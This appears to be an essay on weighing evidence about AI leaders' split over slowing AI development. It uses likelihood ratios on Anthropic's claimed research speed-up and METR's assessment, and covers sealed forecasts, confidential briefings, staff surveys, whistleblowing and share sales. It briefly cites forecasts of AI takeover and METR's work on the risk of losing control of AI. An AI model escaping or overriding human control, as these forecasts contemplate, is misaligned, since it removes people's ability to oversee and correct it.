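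Access for evaluators is a recent test of Amodei's theory. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei published it, as the theory predicts, but two months later OpenAI offered evaluators narrower access. A rival can easily copy a promise without keeping it, so competition will spread the practice only if recruits, customers or reporters check whether each lab has kept its promise.

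## How to weigh the explanations in a given case

Most of what an AI leader does fits more than one explanation. Amodei might have delayed a training run because he fears what the model could do, or because he wanted to look careful while Congress was writing rules. Someone who asks only whether the delay fits an explanation will find support for whichever one he already favours. It is more useful to ask how much more probable the delay is under one explanation than under another, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. A procedure built on this idea has six steps:

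1. Write down the exact claim in dispute.
2. List what the speaker could have known on the day he spoke.
3. Estimate how probable each observation would be if the claim were true, and how probable if it were false.
4. Divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio.
5. Check whether the observations are independent, then multiply the starting odds by the ratios.
6. Say what new evidence would change the result.

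Take the question of whether a company that warns of accelerating AI progress holds real evidence of it, with Anthropic as the example.

### What Amodei claimed and what he could have known

On 12 September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. His claim was about both Anthropic's evidence and the whole industry. The example tests only whether, by that day, Anthropic had internal evidence that its models were improving at least 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025.

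Every figure in METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 supports the claim that progress had sped up at all. The claim that it had at least doubled is much weaker, because METR's central figure was 1.9.

Anthropic had finished training Model 2 in July, and its August risk report included the model's scores. They were mixed, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, which is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Going by the training dates in The Indian Express, Amodei may also have seen early results from Model 3, but probably not final results from Model 4.

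Anthropic also had a written estimate in the August report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above two seemed plausible.

Outsiders could read the public version in August, but they didn't learn what was in the private one until November, after METR had read it. METR's findings cannot have influenced Amodei's essay, but they are evidence of what Anthropic knew when he wrote it.

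### The calculation

The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if Anthropic had the evidence | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| It announces a delay that outsiders cannot verify | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| An outside evaluator confirms the speed-up | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |

Together the ratios multiply the odds by 5. Someone who started at even odds ends at 5 to 1, or 83%.

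The delay counts for little because a company without evidence could announce one almost as easily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the delay, which made it a smaller sacrifice. But Amodei said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. If an evaluator inside the company confirmed this from staff records, the delay would deserve a higher ratio.

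The most important input is the 0.2 chance that METR would have confirmed a speed-up even if Anthropic had no real evidence of one. METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied, which is a reason to set this number high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic removed, so outsiders can do little to check for mistakes. But METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, and a company without evidence of a speed-up would have had little reason to invite them. On balance, 0.2 looks too high, and 0.1 would be easy to defend.

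### How far the answer depends on the inputs

| Change to the example | Starting probability | Combined ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5 | 83% |
| Ignore the delay | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| False confirmation is less likely (0.1) | 50% | 10 | 91% |
| False confirmation is more likely (0.5) | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| The reader starts out doubtful | 20% | 5 | 56% |
| The reader starts out very doubtful | 5% | 5 | 21% |

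Much of the public argument in December was about whether Anthropic's delay was real, but leaving the delay out of the calculation lowers the result by only three percentage points. The starting probability matters far more, and the procedure does not supply it. Two people who agree about every observation can end at 83% and 21% because they started from different probabilities.

Neither figure is enough to decide whether to act. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A person with a lot to lose from waiting could reasonably act at 56%.

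**Independence.** Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning about one observation would not change how likely we think the other is. That is doubtful here. Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors in October, while METR was still working inside the company. Managers who expected an alarming report might have wanted a precaution to announce, whatever their own evidence showed. In that case, the delay's ratio could be close to 1.

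Counting the same evidence several times is a worse mistake. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* and ETV Bharat's article are versions of one news agency story about one METR report. Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7, METR's 1.9 and the 1.97 that METR calculated from the private risk report all come from Anthropic's data. Someone who treated the three estimates as independent confirmations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would go from even odds to 64 to 1, or 98%, instead of the 80% that one confirmation would give.

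Evidence that does not depend on Anthropic would add more. In August two METR researchers, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. An acceleration in these records would be independent evidence, though it could not show which company's models had caused it.

Sam McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. A figure close to METR's would hardly change the result, because it would rest on much the same data. A return to the old rate of progress over the next six months would change it more. If such a return were four times as likely without real evidence as with it, the 83% estimate would fall to 56%.

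It helps when forecasters say in advance which findings would change their timelines. In the title of Redwood Research's post on Mythos, the author said he would "radically shorten" his timelines if Anthropic's employees had really become four times as productive. He defined this as Anthropic finding its AI exactly as useful as having its technical staff work without AI but do four hours' work in every hour. A vaguer condition would have let him decide afterwards whether events had met it.

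### Why this does not explain another leader's opposition

Even if Anthropic had evidence, Huang opposes pacing for lack of it only if seeing it would change his mind. So a person who is 83% sure that Anthropic had evidence may be less sure that lacking it explains Huang's opposition.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that Huang opposes a slowdown because he doesn't know about Anthropic's progress. METR then publishes its findings, and Huang still opposes a slowdown. If ignorance were his reason, he might still have had a 40% chance of staying opposed, because he had seen METR's verdict without the redacted evidence and may not have trusted it. If he had other reasons, the chance might be 90%. The ratio of 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the reader's 50% to about 31%. The other condition, with a probability of 0.83, must also hold for private evidence to explain his opposition, so the probability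 of that explanation is 0.83 × 0.31, or about 26%.

These inputs are as debatable as the earlier ones. Still, the two questions need separate calculations, and strong evidence on the first may do little to change the answer to the second.

### Explanations that overlap

More than one of the four explanations of the leaders' split can be true at once. Huang may think AI is safe, profit from selling chips and want to please the president. It therefore makes no sense to divide 100% among the explanations, the way one could between a company having evidence of a speed-up and not having it.

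One way to weigh an explanation is to ask whether the leader would have taken the same position without it. This test may not identify a single explanation. If Huang's convictions and his interest in Nvidia's sales would each be enough to make him oppose a slowdown, removing either one would not change his position.

The same people also tend to share the same beliefs, interests and access to evidence:

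| Leader | Called AI an extinction risk before 2026 | Sees a frontier lab's internal evidence | Clear financial interest in speed | Supports pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Musk | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zuckerberg | No | Yes | No | No |
| Huang | No | No | Yes | No |

Three yes-or-no factors allow eight combinations, but these six leaders fill only three of them. Zuckerberg's is the only case that separates belief from access. He has access to a lab's evidence but no history of alarm, and he opposes a common slowdown, which suggests that belief matters more. But this is only one case, and his lab may be behind the others. More detail also complicates the table. For example, International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* points out that Musk endorsed the position of a company that pays him for data-centre capacity.

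The factors also cause one another. Suppose that all worried executives and no unworried ones support pacing, whatever evidence they see. If 80 of 100 worried executives and 20 of 100 unworried ones run frontier labs, then 80% of the lab heads support pacing, compared with 20% of the other executives. The lab heads' access to evidence would seem to have a large effect on their support for pacing, although it has none.

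A useful test has to change one factor while the others stay the same, or measure that factor the same way for everyone. Watching the same six people for longer will not solve the problem.

### The same measurements at every lab

Outsiders could see whether the leaders face different evidence if one evaluator measured the pace of progress at every frontier company. If Meta were speeding up as much as Anthropic, a difference in pace could not explain why Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree.

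METR has planned something similar for the risk of losing control of AI. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR would assess each company as a whole, rather than one model at a time, and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Its Frontier Risk Report (2026) took that approach with four companies, but METR has not published a comparison of how fast they are progressing.

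OpenAI has offered a measure that takes less work. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time, and his *AI #196* reports that it asked other companies to publish theirs. Even if they did, the figures would be hard to compare, as Pachocki has conceded.

A full comparison would take many more people or much more time. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Studying five companies at once would need twelve or thirteen people with rare skills. Studying them in turn would take more than a year, and the first results would be out of date by the end. Charnock and colleagues also say that complex tests of AI agents are hard to run reliably and depend on careful choices of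 method, so the evaluator would need to use the same settings at every company.

Companies could also redact different things. In September Amodei proposed barring companies from removing findings merely because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A comparison would require every lab to accept that rule and agree on what counts as a trade secret.

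### Sealed forecasts

A leader with better evidence about AI should make better predictions about it, but may not want to publish them, because a forecast of the next model's abilities could help rivals or move the share price. The leader can instead publish a hash of the forecast now and the forecast itself later, and anyone can check that the two match. A hash is a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the text from the code, and it is practically impossible to find another document with the same code. The leader should add some random text to the forecast before hashing it, so that nobody can find the forecast by trying likely versions.

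Sealing a claim and revealing it later is an old idea. In 1610 Galileo sent out a scrambled sentence about Saturn and explained it months later, which kept his discovery secret while protecting his claim to have made it first. The nearest examples in AI are less formal. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of a future model's results, so METR could in principle compare them with the actual results. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study of forecasts about AI that speeds up AI research. The leaders in this dispute, however, have not made competing sealed forecasts.

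One forecast reveals little about which leader's view is more accurate. Suppose one leader gives an event a 70% chance and another gives it 40%. If it happens, the evidence favors the first leader's view by a ratio of 1.75 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favors the second's by 2 to 1. If the first leader's probabilities are right, the ratio in his favor grows by a factor of about 1.2 per question on average, so it would take about 16 independent questions to reach 20 to 1.

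After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario has an explosion in AI capabilities in 2027, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*. Mowshowitz warns that some people will declare such forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 30% chance of drastic upheaval that year and a sceptic gives 5%. They then give a quiet year chances of 70% and 95%, so a quiet year favours the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.4. The worried forecaster should lose some credibility, but far from all of it.

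Sealed forecasts must also be specific. Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that AI progress would slow, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically by 2030. No outcome could count against that statement, though it may be a fair summary of what researchers knew in February 2026.

The method has weaknesses even with good questions. A company could seal ten different forecasts and reveal only the most accurate, unless a third party registers one per question. Leaders can influence some outcomes, such as when their own models come out. Forecasts about capabilities also don't show whether a leader's policy is wise.

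### Briefing opponents on the same evidence

The most direct way to test whether the leaders disagree because some have private evidence would be to show that evidence to the others. Huang and Zuckerberg would each write down how fast they think Anthropic is improving, how likely they think serious harm is, and whether they favour a common slowdown. They would then attend a confidential briefing and answer again.

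If the briefing changed the leaders' policy as well as their estimates of speed, they probably opposed pacing because they lacked evidence about Anthropic's speed. If it changed only their estimates, that was not the reason. They need to answer separate questions about speed and policy, because calling the briefing "useful" would not show whether either view had changed. Amodei should also take part and see evidence from Meta and Nvidia that might reassure him.

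METR's staff were nearly subjects of such a test, since they had expected little acceleration and changed their minds while inside Anthropic, but they had no company to defend. The 2023 FRI study recorded participants' views before and after discussion. Their views changed little, but they had no private evidence to share.

Anthropic would be unlikely to give Huang or Zuckerberg its training methods, but a neutral reviewer could show them results and incident records without revealing the techniques behind them. Companies have shared sensitive material with governments on similar terms. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of the filters that guard their models, and that the testers found weaknesses, which the companies then fixed.

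The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, and thezvi supports the idea. This would test legislators' views more than those of rival executives, and some of the material might leak.

Leaders could also cheat. Someone who expects others to learn his answers may refuse to change them, or pretend to have been less worried at the start. Keeping individual answers secret would help a little, but with so few participants, people could often guess who had changed his mind.

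### Staff surveys and whistleblowing

Employees see much of the same evidence as their chief executives and have less need to persuade investors or Congress. An anonymous survey with the same questions at every lab could show whether Meta's researchers are calmer about the pace of AI than Anthropic's, or whether only the chief executives differ.

Reporters have gathered hints of what employees say inside the companies. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) draws on interviews with a dozen employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Nine of them said that staff had met to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face break-in, and six said that some workers were urging top executives to pause. When Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Parekh's *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) relays a November Axios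 report, based on conversations with more than two dozen people, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release.

This is good evidence that the worry is not just marketing, because people expressed it in private before they had an audience. It is weak evidence of how common the worry is, because employees who are not worried have less reason to contact a reporter.

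A proper survey would need a random sample and better questions than the ones METR criticised in Anthropic's earlier survey. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders design the survey and the labs run it. The commenter also thought it nearly useless to ask what fraction of the work AI does, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do.

Staff may also fear that managers will identify them. To address this, survey researchers can ask each person to toss a coin secretly, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then doesn't show whether that person means it. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% really mean yes. This method needs a larger sample than asking directly.

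Whistleblowing can reveal what a survey would miss, such as a document that contradicts a public statement. A whistleblower might expose a gap like the one between the two versions of Anthropic's August report, though METR found that one with Anthropic's permission. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and it protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a specific and substantial danger. That protection might not cover an employee whose only concern was that "less than a factor of 2" was a misleading description of 1.97.

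Whistleblowers also come forward selectively. An employee whose company's private and public statements agree has nothing to report, so disclosures can make companies look more deceptive than they are.

When a leader's private remarks become public, they are worth comparing with what the leader says openly. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports, citing several people familiar with the matter, that Altman told a company-wide meeting a few days before Amodei's September essay that OpenAI might slow development, perhaps together with other labs, though some might refuse. His public position that weekend was much the same. This is evidence against the idea that he was only performing, but probably weak evidence, because he must have known that remarks to the whole company could leak.

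### Share sales and spending plans

People's financial decisions sometimes reveal views they would not state in an interview. Executives of listed American companies must generally report trades in their company's shares within two business days, so outsiders can now track Amodei's trades as well as Huang's.

The date of a share sale can be misleading because many executives sell under plans they set up in advance to avoid accusations of insider trading. They must wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade. Huang, for example, sold about $1 billion of Nvidia shares in 2025 under a plan he had adopted that March. A sale the day after an alarming test result may therefore reflect a decision made months earlier, so the date the plan was adopted is more informative than the date of the sale.

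A leader's AI shareholdings can be some evidence of the profits they expect, but very little evidence of how dangerous they think AI will be. Someone who expects rapid progress and a good outcome has reason to keep the shares. Someone who expects rapid progress and a catastrophe might sell and enjoy the money, or might not care, because shares and cash would be equally worthless afterwards.

Giving shares away is easier to interpret. In November Coxon pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. If he keeps the pledge, nobody can say he is trying to move the share price for his own benefit, though he could still be wrong about the risk.

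Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 may be a smaller sacrifice for safety than it looks. International Business Times reports that OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027. If the company had no firm plan to list sooner, Altman gave up little by ruling out 2026.

Spending plans share some of these problems, since a large budget shows only that managers expect demand for AI. How a company divides its resources is more revealing. Charnock and colleagues note that a shift of computing power and staff towards internal use can indicate how quickly a lab is automating its research. A shift of staff from capabilities to safety would be evidence that its leaders take the risk seriously, if outsiders can check that the work of those staff changed and not only their job titles.
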